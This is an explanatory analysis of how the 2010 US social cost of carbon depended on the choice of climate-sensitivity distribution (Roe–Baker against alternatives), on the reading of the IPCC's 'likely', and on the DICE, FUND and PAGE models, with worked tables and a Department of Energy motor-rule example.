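The IPCC's curves have another problem as a benchmark. In its comparison figure, the IPCC had redrawn the curves based on temperature records so that they all started from a uniform prior for ECS. Roe and Baker's formula is mathematically equivalent to starting from a uniform prior for feedbacks, which gives high ECS values much less weight. The 95th percentiles are therefore close partly by coincidence.

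The group acknowledged that its chosen curve fits the IPCC's statement less well at the low end. The IPCC had called an ECS above 1.5 °C "very likely," meaning a probability "greater than 90 percent," while the calibrated Roe–Baker curve gives it almost 99 percent. The group noted that the two are consistent, but that the curve "reflects a greater degree of certainty" about very low values than the IPCC had expressed.

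This extra certainty comes from the same formula as the long upper tail. Low values of ECS are spread over a wide band of f, so a value of f two standard deviations below its mean still gives an ECS of 1.6 °C. The curve therefore has less probability than the other candidates at very low values and more at very high ones. Both differences raise its mean, which is the highest of all the candidates.

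### How much depended on the shape of the curve

The IPCC had not said how to divide the probability outside its range between low and high values. The group's constraints don't settle the matter either, which leaves it to the shape of the curve. Refitting all four candidates to the three constraints gives the following percentages, which are not in the group's table:

| | Roe–Baker | Log-normal | Gamma | Weibull |
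|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 2 °C | 13% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Probability above 4.5 °C | 20% | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| Probability above 6 °C | 9% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The log-normal curve splits the remaining probability evenly between values below 2 °C and values above 4.5 °C, because 4.5 is one and a half times 3 and 3 is one and a half times 2. This gives the same one-in-six chance of an ECS above 4.5 °C that Socolow calculated from the IPCC's wording. The chance is one in five with Roe–Baker and one in eight with Weibull. By picking a family of curves, the group also answered a question the IPCC's authors had been unable to agree on.

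The two distributions differ more at higher sensitivities. An ECS above 6 °C is about eight times as probable under Roe–Baker as under Weibull, although the two have the same median and the same probability between 2 and 4.5 °C. Comparing only the means would hide most of this difference, because the Roe–Baker mean is just 14 percent higher (3.50 °C against 3.07 °C).

If damage rises with the square of warming, as it does in DICE, the average of ECS squared is a better guide to expected damage than the average of ECS. The average square is about 10.8 for the Weibull curve and 14.9 for Roe–Baker, which is nearly 40 percent higher. This only roughly indicates the effect on a dollar value, because it leaves out the slow approach to the long-run temperature, discounting, and everything else in the models.

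### How much depended on the meaning of "likely"

The other test keeps the curve and changes the reading of the word. Suppose that the lead authors, before making any allowance for unknown errors, had put the chance of an ECS between 2 and 4.5 °C at 80 or 90 percent. With the median still at 3 °C and the limit still at 10 °C, the probability of an ECS above 6 °C becomes:

| Probability of 2 to 4.5 °C | Log-normal | Roe–Baker |
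|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 5% | 9% |
| 80 percent | 1.4% | 5% |
| 90 percent | 0.25% | 1.7% |

For the log-normal curve, moving from two-thirds to 80 percent cuts the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C by more than two-thirds, and moving to 90 percent nearly eliminates it. The Roe–Baker tail shrinks less, as Roe and Baker's argument would suggest, but still falls to about a fifth of its original size.

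The choice of curve and the reading of "likely" are comparable in importance. A Roe–Baker curve fitted with "likely" as 80 percent has about the same probability above 6 °C as a log-normal curve fitted with "likely" as two-thirds. The group discussed the choice of curve at length, with a table, two reasons and a comparison with 21 studies. It covered the reading of "likely" in one line of its list of constraints, and tested no value other than two-thirds in its discussion of the fit.

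The 80 percent reading is also plausible. It requires a standard deviation of about 0.13 for f, the same as in the climate models that Soden and Held analyzed. A 90 percent reading is harder to defend because it requires a standard deviation of less than 0.10, which is lower than Roe and Baker found in any published distribution. Many of the studies based on temperature records also had 95th percentiles far above 4.5 °C.

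The chances in the table fall from about one in eleven at the top to one in four hundred at the bottom. All of them are compatible with the IPCC's central value, range and minimum. Only the remark that values well above 4.5 °C "still cannot be excluded" could rule out the smallest figures, and it includes no number.

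## How did the distribution become a dollar value?

The calibrated Roe–Baker distribution was one of three inputs that the working group imposed on DICE, FUND and PAGE. The others were five projections of the world's population, output and emissions, and three discount rates. The group left almost everything else to the modelers, including how much damage a given amount of warming does.

### One run of one model

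Each run starts with a value of ECS drawn at random from the distribution. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon then followed these steps:

1. Enter one projection of population, output and emissions through 2300.
2. Calculate the temperature and the economic damage in every year. This is the baseline.
3. Add a pulse of extra carbon dioxide in one year, such as 2010.
4. Calculate the temperature and damage again for all later years.
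5. Subtract the baseline damage from the new damage, year by year.
6. Discount each difference back to the year of the pulse, and add them up.
7. Divide the total by the size of the pulse. DICE and FUND count tons of carbon, so their results also need multiplying by 12/44 to give dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

If a pulse of a billion tons causes extra damage with a present value of $20 billion, the SCC for that run is $20.

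The end date of 2300 was a compromise between the models' defaults. PAGE stopped at 2200, DICE at 2595 and FUND at 3000, and keeping those dates would have caused some of the difference between their results. The published projections stopped at 2100, so the group extended them by assuming that population growth would decline to zero by 2200 and growth in output per person to zero by 2300. More than two-thirds of the years in each run therefore rest on the group's extrapolation, although discounting greatly reduces their weight.

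The group ran the calculation 10,000 times for each combination of model, projection and discount rate, drawing a new ECS value each time. In DICE, only ECS changed from run to run. FUND and PAGE also drew values for many other uncertain quantities. In the later versions that the National Academies reviewed in 2016, FUND had 61 of these and PAGE had 56, most of them in the damage calculations.

### From 45 distributions to four values

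Three models, five projections and three discount rates make 45 combinations, each with its own distribution of 10,000 estimates. The group considered this far too many for a regulatory analysis. For each discount rate it pooled the 15 distributions from the different models and projections, giving each the same weight. That left three distributions of 150,000 estimates each, from which the group took four values for a ton emitted in 2010:

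| Discount rate | Statistic | SCC in 2007 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Average | $4.70 |
| 3 percent | Average (the "central value") | $21.40 |
| 2.5 percent | Average | $35.10 |
| 3 percent | 95th percentile | $64.90 |

The group's summary gives these values as $5, $21, $35 and $65. The $65 value represents worse-than-expected outcomes. All four rise over time because the models project that a ton will do more harm when the world is already under greater stress from climate change. The central value rises to $26 for a ton emitted in 2020 and $45 for one emitted in 2050.

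The group never averaged across discount rates, and the National Academies later endorsed keeping them separate. A discount rate partly reflects a value judgment about how much the future should count, so averaging over several rates would mix that judgment with uncertainty about the facts. The choice of rate also matters because cutting it from 5 to 2.5 percent multiplies the average SCC by more than seven.

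### How far apart the models were

The pooled averages hide a wide gap between the models. The table shows the average SCC for each projection at a 3 percent discount rate. Four of the projections assume little or no climate policy and are named after the energy models that produced them. In the fifth, greenhouse gases stabilize at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

| Projection | World output in 2100 (trillions of 2005 dollars) | CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tons) | DICE | PAGE | FUND |
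|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | 397 | 60 | $35.80 | $39.50 | $8.20 |
| MERGE | 268 | 118 | $22.00 | $22.30 | $8.00 |
| MESSAGE | 335 | 43 | $29.80 | $30.30 | $3.60 |
| MiniCAM | 370 | 81 | $28.80 | $31.80 | $10.20 |
| Stabilization | 338 | 13 | $24.90 | $25.40 | −$0.20 |
| Average | | | $28.30 | $29.80 | $6.00 |

DICE and PAGE produce similar averages, and FUND's is about a fifth of theirs. In the stabilization case, an extra ton does slightly more good than harm in FUND, where moderate warming and extra carbon dioxide benefit some regions and crops.

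The central value therefore depended heavily on equal weighting. It would have been $29 instead of $21 with only DICE and PAGE, and $6 with FUND alone. The working group said it used equal weights to avoid favoring any model or projection, but it did not argue that the three models were equally likely to be right.

Among the projections, MERGE has by far the highest emissions but gives the lowest SCC in both DICE and PAGE, because damage in these models is a share of world output and MERGE has the poorest world in 2100. IMAGE has about half of MERGE's emissions that year but a much richer world, so each extra ton costs more.

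The averages also depend on rare, extreme runs. In PAGE under the IMAGE projection, the median SCC is $16.50, but the average is $39.50, almost as high as the 75th percentile. FUND has the lowest average and the widest spread. At 3 percent, the standard deviation is about $14 in DICE, $58 in PAGE and $128 in FUND.

Individual estimates ranged from −$5,192 to $66,116 per ton across all three discount rates. The variance and skewness the group published for each model imply that the highest estimate came from FUND at the 2.5 percent rate, because no other set of results is spread widely enough to include it. That estimate alone adds about 44 cents to an average of 150,000 estimates.

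### Why the same ECS had different effects in each model

The group gave all three models the same ECS distribution. But ECS determines only how much the planet eventually warms, and the SCC also depends on how quickly it warms, because later damage counts for less.

The National Academies explained the connection between ECS and warming time with a "one-box" model, which treats the climate system as a single body that warms evenly. When carbon dioxide doubles, the initial imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy is the same whatever the value of ECS, so the body starts warming at the same speed. If ECS is higher, the body must warm more to reach equilibrium, and the time this takes is proportional to ECS.

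This is why doubling ECS raises the transient climate response (TCR), the warming after 70 years of steadily rising carbon dioxide, by only 40 percent. In the one-box model, TCR works out as:

TCR = ECS × [1 − (τ/70) × (1 − e^(−70/τ))]

Here τ is the response time, the number of years the body takes to cover about 63 percent of the distance to its final temperature after a sudden change. With an ECS of 3 °C and a τ of 25 years, TCR is 2 °C. Doubling ECS to 6 °C also doubles τ to 50 years, and TCR rises to only 2.8 °C. If τ had stayed at 25 years, TCR would have doubled to 4 °C.

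The next table applies the same model to a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. The last column shows what $100 of damage in each year is worth at the start, discounted at 3 percent.

| Years after doubling | ECS 3 °C | ECS 6 °C, slower response | ECS 6 °C, same response time | Present value of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.9 °C | 2.4 °C | 3.8 °C | $48 |
| 50 | 2.6 °C | 3.8 °C | 5.2 °C | $23 |
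| 100 | 2.9 °C | 5.2 °C | 5.9 °C | $5 |
| 200 | 3.0 °C | 5.9 °C | 6.0 °C | $0.27 |

With the slower response, an ECS of 6 °C produces only half a degree more warming than an ECS of 3 °C after 25 years, when damage still counts for nearly half its value. Most of the difference appears later, when discounting has removed most of that value. If both had the same response time, an ECS of 6 °C would produce twice as much warming as an ECS of 3 °C from the beginning.

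DICE and FUND resemble the slower case because, as the National Academies describe them, a higher ECS lengthens the time each model takes to approach its final temperature. DICE also has a separate deep ocean that slows surface warming. The working group's version of PAGE has no such adjustment, so its temperatures respond more strongly to a change in ECS. In the Academies' comparison, PAGE was the most sensitive of the three models to ECS and FUND the least. Damage also rose the most with warming in PAGE and the least in FUND, which widened the gap between them.

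The slower response has a physical justification. It keeps a high ECS at least roughly compatible with the warming that scientists have already measured, whereas a planet with a high ECS and a fast response should have warmed more by now. In the standard 2009 version of PAGE, TCR and the response time are inputs and ECS follows from them. The group's version takes ECS directly from the common distribution and leaves the response time unchanged. Giving the models a common ECS thus removed a link that PAGE's developer had built in. (The Academies examined newer versions of the models than the ones behind the 2010 values, so the details may have differed in 2010.)

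DICE gives the clearest view of what the ECS distribution did to the SCC, since nothing else varied between draws. Assuming that a higher ECS always gives a higher SCC, each percentile of ECS corresponds to the same percentile of the SCC. These are the results for the IMAGE projection:

| | ECS | SCC at 5 percent | SCC at 3 percent | SCC at 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.72 °C | $5.40 | $14.50 | $21.40 |
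| Median | 3.00 °C | $10.00 | $31.60 | $46.80 |
| 95th percentile | 7.14 °C | $18.70 | $70.80 | $111.10 |
| Average | 3.50 °C | $10.80 | $35.80 | $54.20 |

ECS rises by a factor of 2.4 from the median to the 95th percentile. If the SCC grew with the square of ECS, as it would if the climate responded without delay, it would rise by a factor of 5.7. In DICE it rises by a factor of 2.2 at a discount rate of 3 percent and 1.9 at 5 percent. Discounting and the climate's slow response together offset most of the extra damage from a high ECS.

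The last row shows the effect of using a distribution instead of a single value for ECS. At a 3 percent discount rate, a single DICE run with ECS at the median of 3 °C would have given $31.60, while the full distribution gives $35.80, or 13 percent more. This difference is much smaller than the effect of the discount rate or of including FUND.

PAGE's average is more than twice its median, but its results can't be separated in the same way because ECS, the damage exponent and many other quantities all varied at once.

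The National Academies concluded that ECS is less useful than TCR and two related measures for predicting how temperature responds to emissions over periods of less than a century. One of the two related measures is the time between a pulse of carbon dioxide emissions and the peak warming it causes. This is about a decade in the comprehensive climate models that the National Academies used for comparison. It is generally longer in DICE, FUND and PAGE, and differs between them by decades. The comparison is inexact because the experiments were not set up identically. Even so, a model that delays warming also discounts the resulting damage more heavily.

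### What the pooled results mean

At a 3 percent discount rate, 5 percent of the pooled estimates are above $64.90. The National Academies described the pooled results as a frequency distribution, a count of how often the runs produced each value, and concluded that it does not fully characterize uncertainty about the SCC. They warned against treating a share like this as a probability, in this case a 5 percent chance that the true SCC is above $64.90.

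The counts can be treated as probabilities only if the three models are equally likely to be right and each projection has a one in five chance of coming true. The working group did not claim either. It had considered assigning probabilities to the projections but found too little information to do so rigorously. The models would also have to include every important source of uncertainty, and the Academies knew of no model that does.

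ECS was an exception because its probabilities came at least partly from an expert panel's judgment. Pooling combined those probabilities with weights that nobody had offered as probabilities. A reader who sees a smooth distribution of 150,000 estimates can't tell which parts reflect evidence and which reflect the decision to count each model once.

Roughly 70 percent of the estimates above the 95th percentile, $64.90, appear to come from PAGE, based on interpolation between the percentiles that the group published for each model. Without PAGE, the 95th percentile would have been about $55, even with the same ECS distribution.

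The group's four values also included a high estimate but no matching low one. The National Academies recommended showing both, with equal prominence, for each discount rate. By the same kind of interpolation, the 5th percentile at a 3 percent discount rate would have been around −$9 per ton, and nearly all the estimates below it came from FUND.

### The four values in a rule on electric motors

Agencies began using the new values almost immediately. On 9 March 2010, the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2010) set minimum efficiencies for small electric motors. The department expected the standards to prevent about 112 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions by reducing the electricity used by motors sold from 2015 to 2045.

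The simplest way to value this is to multiply the tons by each SCC. The department instead used the higher SCC for each later year, discounted the results to the present and converted them to 2009 dollars. The last column adds the carbon benefit to buyers' electricity savings and subtracts the higher price of the motors. It also includes small amounts for other pollutants.

| SCC for 2010 | 112 million tons × SCC | Department's carbon benefit | Total net benefit |
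|---|---|---|---|
| $4.70 | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| $21.40 | $2.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $7.3 billion |
| $35.10 | $3.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| $64.90 | $7.3 billion | $6.1 billion | $11.4 billion |

The carbon benefit is almost 16 times as large in the last row as in the first, but the rule passes a cost-benefit test in every row. It would pass even with an SCC of zero, because savings to buyers alone exceed the costs by $5.3 billion.

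(The totals mix discount rates. The Department of Energy discounted buyers' savings at 7 percent but carbon benefits at 2.5, 3 or 5 percent. The National Academies later recommended combining SCC values with other costs and benefits at consistent rates. When the department discounted buyers' savings at 3 percent instead, they came to $12.5 billion, so the conclusion would be the same.)

An SCC could still have changed how strict the standard was. The department compared eight efficiency levels for polyphase motors, which run on three-phase power, and eight for capacitor-start motors, which run on ordinary single-phase power. In both groups, the level it adopted, with some adjustments, had the highest net benefit under all four SCC values. The department's figures imply that a different level would have had the highest net benefit only if the SCC for 2010 had reached about $140 per ton for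 capacitor-start motors or about $155 for polyphase motors, both more than twice the highest of the four values.

The choice of SCC made a difference only for an option the department rejected, the second-strictest standard for polyphase motors. Buyers as a group would have lost money under that standard. With the carbon benefit included, the net result would have been a loss of $150 million at an SCC of $4.70, a gain of $130 million at $21.40, and a gain of $840 million at $64.90. An agency that adopted the strictest standard with a positive net benefit would therefore have chosen differently depending on the SCC.

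The Department of Energy used a different rule. The law required the most efficient standard that was technologically feasible and "economically justified," considering seven factors, including the effects on manufacturers and buyers. The department started with the level that saved the most energy and worked down until it found one it considered justified. Along the way, it rejected a level for polyphase motors that had a positive net benefit at all four SCC values but would have raised lifetime costs for about two-thirds of the buyers of a typical motor.

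## Would another distribution have been as defensible, and how far would it have moved the number?

The working group preferred the Roe–Baker curve mainly because it was the only candidate based on climate theory. Roe and Baker had made a stronger claim in 2007, calling the shape of published ECS distributions "an inevitable and general consequence" of the nature of the climate system. Other scientists disputed this, and some of their objections are directly relevant to the group's choice.

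### How much of the curve is physics?

The theory, ECS = 1.2 / (1 − f), turns any distribution for the feedback factor f into a distribution for ECS, so it doesn't determine which curve to use. The Roe–Baker curve also assumes that f is normally distributed, but other distributions are possible. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, suggested log-normal, gamma or beta distributions for 1 − f, which would give ECS a finite mean without any cutoff.

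The log-normal distribution follows from the same formula as Roe–Baker, with a different assumption about f. If 1 − f is log-normal, then so is ECS, because 1.2 divided by a log-normal quantity is also log-normal. This is awkward for the working group, which had described its log-normal candidate as an arbitrary choice of shape.

A fairer test compares what each candidate distribution implies about feedbacks. The first three rows below convert the group's published ECS percentiles into values of f. The last row divides the distance from the median ECS to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. This ratio is 1 for a symmetric distribution.

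| | Roe–Baker | Log-normal | Gamma | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of f | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Median of f | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95th percentile of f | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Asymmetry of ECS | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The Weibull curve is hard to defend because it gives a probability of more than 5 percent that f is negative, meaning that feedbacks on balance reduce warming. In the climate models that Roe and Baker used, zero is almost five standard deviations below the average f. The log-normal curve is much easier to defend because it only requires f to be more uncertain on the low side than on the high side.

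The asymmetry measure comes from *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011), the fullest defense of the skewed shape. Their version of the Roe–Baker model, with a mean f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, scores 4.0. They changed one assumption at a time to see what would lower the score. They make a convincing case against any symmetric curve for ECS, because symmetry would require either cutting the standard deviation of f about ten-thousandfold or using a distribution of f that leans very heavily toward low values.

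It is less convincing against a log-normal curve. To reach a score of 2, Roe and Armour needed a standard deviation of 0.07 or a moderate lean in f toward low values. They considered even these changes implausibly large, and gave several reasons to expect f to be roughly symmetric:

- The feedback factor is a sum of many feedbacks, and sums of many independent quantities tend toward a normal distribution.
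- Studies of observed warming had found an approximately normal f.
- The model reproduces the spread of ECS in climateprediction.net, a project that ran one climate model thousands of times with different settings.
- Uncertainty about f is tied to uncertainty about the forcing, which is nearly symmetric.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. In the models that Soden and Held analyzed, clouds account for almost 90 percent of the variance in f, so the total has roughly whatever shape the cloud feedback has. (Cloud feedback is itself a sum of several processes, which helps a little.)

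The last reason is the best one. Observed warming implies that f is roughly 1 − 0.3 × (forcing − ocean heat uptake) ÷ warming. This relationship is linear, so a symmetric error in the forcing produces a symmetric error in f. Roe and Armour put the forcing minus ocean heat uptake at 0.90 watts per square meter, with a standard deviation of 0.55, and the warming at 0.76 °C. That gives an f of about 0.64, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The working group's standard deviation of 0.185 lies between 0.22 and the 0.13 from climate models, so its spread was reasonable.

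The National Academies also supported a curve skewed toward high values. Besides noting that many symmetric distributions of f produce a long upper tail, they observed that the processes scientists leave out of their estimates mainly affect the upper bound on ECS. These arguments favor a skewed curve over a symmetric one, but they don't establish that the skew should be 3.2 rather than 2.

### The charge of a mathematical artifact

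Hannart and colleagues are often cited for calling Roe and Baker's result a mathematical artifact. They were objecting to the claim that learning more about feedbacks would hardly narrow the range for ECS, not to the long tail, and they agreed that the formula amplifies uncertainty.

Roe and Baker based this claim on the probability that ECS lies between 4.5 and 8 °C. With a mean f of 0.65, that probability stays between 18 and 20 percent as the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10. But a fixed interval above the median is a poor measure of uncertainty, because as the curve narrows, about as much probability moves into the interval from above 8 °C as moves out of it to below 4.5 °C. In the same calculation, the chance of an ECS above 8 °C falls from about 12 percent to 2 percent. When Hannart and colleagues measured uncertainty by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles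 instead, the uncertainty about ECS shrank roughly in proportion to the uncertainty about f.

Roe and Armour replied that the critics had overreached and that the probability of exceeding 4.5 °C remains "stubbornly persistent." In this example, that probability does fall from 31 to 20 percent, more slowly than the extreme tail. The critics' measure is more useful for the SCC because average damage depends on the whole distribution, including how far values lie above 4.5 °C.

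### What happens when f is close to 1

The formula assumes that feedbacks have the same strength at every temperature. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argued that this assumption fails exactly where it produces the long tail. They added a term for feedbacks that change as the planet warms:

forcing = (1 − f)/0.3 × warming + a × warming²

When f is 0.5, the first term is large, and a small value of a makes little difference. When f is 1, the first term disappears. The original formula then gives infinite warming, but the new one gives √(forcing/a). For a forcing of 4 watts per square meter, that is 2 °C when a is 1 and 6.3 °C when a is 0.1.

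The climate scientist James Annan called the point elegant in a blog post, *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), but wasn't sure how much it mattered, since a small value of *a* still allows a high ECS. How much it matters therefore depends on the size of *a*. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, collected 12 estimates of *a* from published model studies, all within about 0.06 of zero. Eight are positive, which shortens the tail, and four are negative, which lengthens it. Zaliapin and Ghil had used values of 0.1, 1 and 10.

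This is a good answer to the claim that the tail is a mathematical error. But Roe and Baker also wrote that *a* would have to be almost ten times larger than these estimates to matter much, and Roe's later paper with Armour doesn't support that. In that paper, an *a* of 0.06 lowers the asymmetry of ECS from 4.0 to 2.8, and an *a* of 0.11 lowers it to 2.0 and removes nearly all values above 8 °C. The extreme tail is noticeably too long if the true *a* is near the top of the published range, but the original formula is fine if *a* is near the average of the 12 estimates, about 0.005.

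Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, insisted that reliable climate predictions are worth pursuing and that scientists need both linear and nonlinear methods. Much of the disagreement concerns climate sensitivities above 10 °C, which the working group had already excluded from its SCC calculation.

### Tails that came from the prior

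The group's second reason for choosing Roe–Baker was that its 95th percentile, 7.1 °C, matched those in the underlying studies. The critics had a stronger case against this reason, because many of those studies had started from a uniform prior for ECS.

The result then depends on the upper limit the researcher chooses for the prior. Raising that limit from 10 to 20 °C increases the prior probability of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C from 55 to 78 percent. When the data can't rule out high values, much of that probability remains in the result.

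Annan and Hargreaves made this argument in a 2009 paper on probabilistic estimates of ECS. They wrote in the abstract, which the climate scientist Judith Curry reproduces in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, that the uniform prior has "unacceptable properties." With priors they considered reasonable, the 95th percentile of ECS came out close to 4 °C and certainly well below 6 °C. Annan later criticized the IPCC for keeping the long tail. He thought a value slightly under 2 °C much more plausible than anything above 4.5 °C, as dana1981 (2013) recounts on the website Skeptical Science.

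Lewis and Grünwald (2017), in *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They tried to construct a prior that would affect the result as little as possible, and found that a uniform prior gave very different results because it was unintentionally informative.

These objections apply to the group's benchmark but not to the Roe–Baker formula, which does not assume a uniform prior for ECS. But the tails of the critics' own distributions also depend on their priors. An expert who doubts an ECS of 6 °C before seeing data this weak will usually still doubt it afterward.

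Curry went further, arguing that scientists knew too little about ECS to justify any precise probability distribution, including Annan and Hargreaves's, and that researchers should consider methods that give upper and lower bounds on a probability instead. Such methods would have given the working group a range of average SCCs, one for each distribution that fits the evidence, rather than a single average. The group could have approximated that range by running its models with two or three of its fitted curves.

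### A narrower curve with the same center

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2015) offered a rival distribution in *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change*. The team included William Nordhaus, who created DICE, and David Anthoff, who co-developed FUND. They ran six integrated assessment models with common assumptions about uncertainty. For ECS, they considered only studies that combined several lines of evidence. The IPCC's 2013 report had highlighted five such studies.

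They could not simply multiply the five distributions together, because the studies shared some of their evidence. They picked the one by Olsen and colleagues (2012), which climate scientists had recommended and which fell in the middle of the five. A log-normal curve with a median of 3.03 °C and a mean of 3.13 °C fitted it almost perfectly. The center of this curve barely differs from that of the working group's curve, but its standard deviation is 0.84 °C, against 1.6 °C for the group's.

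The parameters that Gillingham and colleagues published make it possible to check this curve against the IPCC's 2007 statement:

| | Working group's Roe–Baker | Olsen and colleagues, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1.5 °C | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Probability of 2 to 4.5 °C | 66.7% | 88% |
| Probability above 4.5 °C | 20% | 7% |
| Probability above 6 °C | 9% | 0.5% |
| 95th percentile | 7.1 °C | 4.7 °C |

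Both curves satisfy the IPCC's "likely" and "very likely" claims. It is a matter of judgment whether a half-percent probability of values above 6 °C is consistent with the remark that values well above 4.5 °C "still cannot be excluded".

The narrower curve has weaknesses too. Olsen and colleagues built their prior by treating evidence from today's climate and the last ice age as independent, and they made a similar assumption about the observations they added. If the sources share errors, 0.84 °C is too small. The IPCC warned of this problem with combined estimates in 2007. Olsen and colleagues also relied on a single climate model.

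Two of the five studies, by Annan and Hargreaves and by Hegerl and colleagues, date from 2006. So although the working group could not have used a 2012 study in 2010, it could have used a curve based on combined evidence. That curve would have been about as defensible at the time as Roe–Baker. The log-normal candidate in the group's table lay between those two curves.

### Changing the shape

The group's DICE results for the IMAGE projection at a 3 percent discount rate give a way to estimate the effect of another shape on the SCC. A quadratic curve through the SCC at the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of ECS reproduces the published Roe–Baker average of $35.80 to within about 10 cents. Applying the same curve to other distributions gives these approximate results, which are not the group's own:

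| ECS distribution | Average SCC | Change | 95th percentile of SCC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe–Baker | $35.80 | | $70.80 | |
| Log-normal | $33.70 | −6% | $62 | −12% |
| Olsen and colleagues | $32.70 | −9% | $50 | −29% |
| Weibull | $31.50 | −12% | $55 | −22% |

Changing the curve hardly moves the average. Even the Weibull curve, which is hard to defend, lowers it by only an eighth. The 95th percentile moves two to three times as much in percentage terms, so the choice of curve mattered more for the group's worse-than-expected value than for its averages.

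These figures apply only to DICE. PAGE responds more strongly to ECS, and the pooled average would probably have fallen somewhat further. Still, the long argument over the upper tail concerned a part of the distribution that discounting and the climate's slow response had already made less important. Roe and Armour ended their own defense of the skewed shape on a similar note. Very high temperatures would take thousands of years to develop, they pointed out, and "arguments about the details of the pdf shape are not" important. ("Pdf" is short for probability density function.)

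### Moving the center

A lower median has a much larger effect. On the same DICE curve, reducing ECS from 3 to 2 °C cuts the SCC by 42 percent, from $31.60 to about $18.

Several studies after 2010 put the median near 2 °C using the energy-budget method, which divides observed warming by the difference between forcing and ocean heat uptake. In the best known, Otto and colleagues (2013) estimated an ECS of 2.0 °C, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1.2 to 3.9 °C. Fifteen of the 17 authors were also lead authors on the IPCC's 2013 report. Two years earlier, Roe and Armour had used the same kind of calculation and found a median of 3.0 °C and a range of 1.5 to 12.1 °C.

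With Roe and Armour's figure for warming, raising the forcing minus ocean uptake from 0.9 to 1.4 watts per square meter lowers ECS from about 3 to 2 °C. That 0.5-watt increase is smaller than the standard deviation they gave for their estimate. New data on aerosols and the oceans could therefore move the median by 1 °C without contradicting the earlier work.

Patrick Michaels, of the libertarian Cato Institute, used such studies in testimony against the federal SCC. He compared the working group's median of 3.0 °C and 95th percentile of 7.1 °C with averages of about 2.0 and 3.5 °C in research published since 2011, and called the group's curve scientifically indefensible. He also collected reruns of the models. Dayaratna and Kreutzer ran DICE and FUND with Otto and colleagues' distribution, and Chris Hope, PAGE's developer, did the same with PAGE. Waldhoff and colleagues had earlier tested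 a lower mean ECS in FUND. *Empirically-constrained climate sensitivity and the social cost of carbon* (Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer, 2017) used an energy-budget estimate by Lewis and Curry.

| Study | Model | New ECS input | Average SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayaratna and Kreutzer (2013) | DICE | Otto and colleagues | 42, 41 and 35% lower at discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5% |
| Dayaratna and Kreutzer (2014) | FUND | Otto and colleagues | From $30 to $11, $17 to $6 and $2 to $0 at the same rates |
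| Hope (2013) | PAGE | Otto and colleagues | 35% lower |
| Waldhoff and colleagues (2011) | FUND | Mean of 2.0 °C instead of 3.0 °C | From $8 to $3 in 1995 dollars |
| Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer (2017) | DICE | Lewis and Curry | 30 to 50% lower, depending on the discount rate |
| Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer (2017) | FUND | Lewis and Curry | More than 80% lower |

Michaels had an interest in a low number, but the results are consistent with one another, and the 41 percent fall for DICE is almost the same as the figure from the group's own percentiles. FUND's estimate falls by the largest percentage because a lower ECS keeps more of its runs in the range where warming is beneficial. Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer found that a negative SCC became much more likely.

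Applying each model's reduction under Otto and colleagues' distribution to its 2010 average gives about $17 for DICE, $19 for PAGE and $2 for FUND. The central value would then have been about $13 instead of $21. This figure is rough because the reruns used later versions of the models.

Most of the low estimates didn't exist in 2010, so they are a reason to update the curve, not evidence that the government's original choice was wrong. Michaels's averages also treat the new results as independent measurements, although one paper supplied eight of the 32 and many of the studies relied on similar temperature records. In his testimony, Michaels mentioned but dismissed a 2014 study by Sherwood and colleagues that pointed to a high ECS.

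The main scientific reply is that recent warming may understate ECS. The energy-budget method assumes that feedbacks will be as strong in the future as they have been so far. If the regions that warm last have stronger amplifying feedbacks, long-run warming will be greater than estimates based on the past century and a half of data. In 2016, the National Academies described assumptions about this slow adjustment as still contested.

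Evidence from the distant past gives a partial check, since the climate then had time to adjust. Lewis and Grünwald summarized the ice-age and similar evidence in the IPCC's 2013 report as a median of 2.75 °C, with an 80 percent chance of a value between 1 and 6 °C. When they combined it with Lewis and Curry's estimate, the median was 1.87 °C and the 5th to 95th percentile range 1.1 to 4.05 °C. The more precise recent data dominated, so the result still depends on whether those data are biased. (Even this low estimate has an asymmetry of 2.8, close to the working group's 3.2. The critics who wanted a lower ECS mostly kept the skewed shape.)

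The reply is also weaker for the SCC than for ECS, because discounting removes nearly all the value of damage from feedbacks that take centuries to appear. Curry, writing about the National Academies' report, noted that energy-budget estimates of the transient climate response are much harder to criticize than those of ECS. She proposed running the models with two distributions, one from climate models and one from observed warming. Comparing the results would have shown officials how much the SCC depends on a dispute they couldn't settle.

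### Climate sensitivity beside the other inputs

The next table puts these changes on one scale. Each row starts from the 2010 central value of $21.40 and changes one thing.

| Change | SCC |
|---|---|
| Discount rate of 5 percent | $4.70 |
| FUND alone | $6 |
| Otto and colleagues' ECS distribution | About $13 |
| Log-normal curve, if all models respond as DICE does | About $20 |
| DICE and PAGE without FUND | $29 |
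| Discount rate of 2.5 percent | $35.10 |

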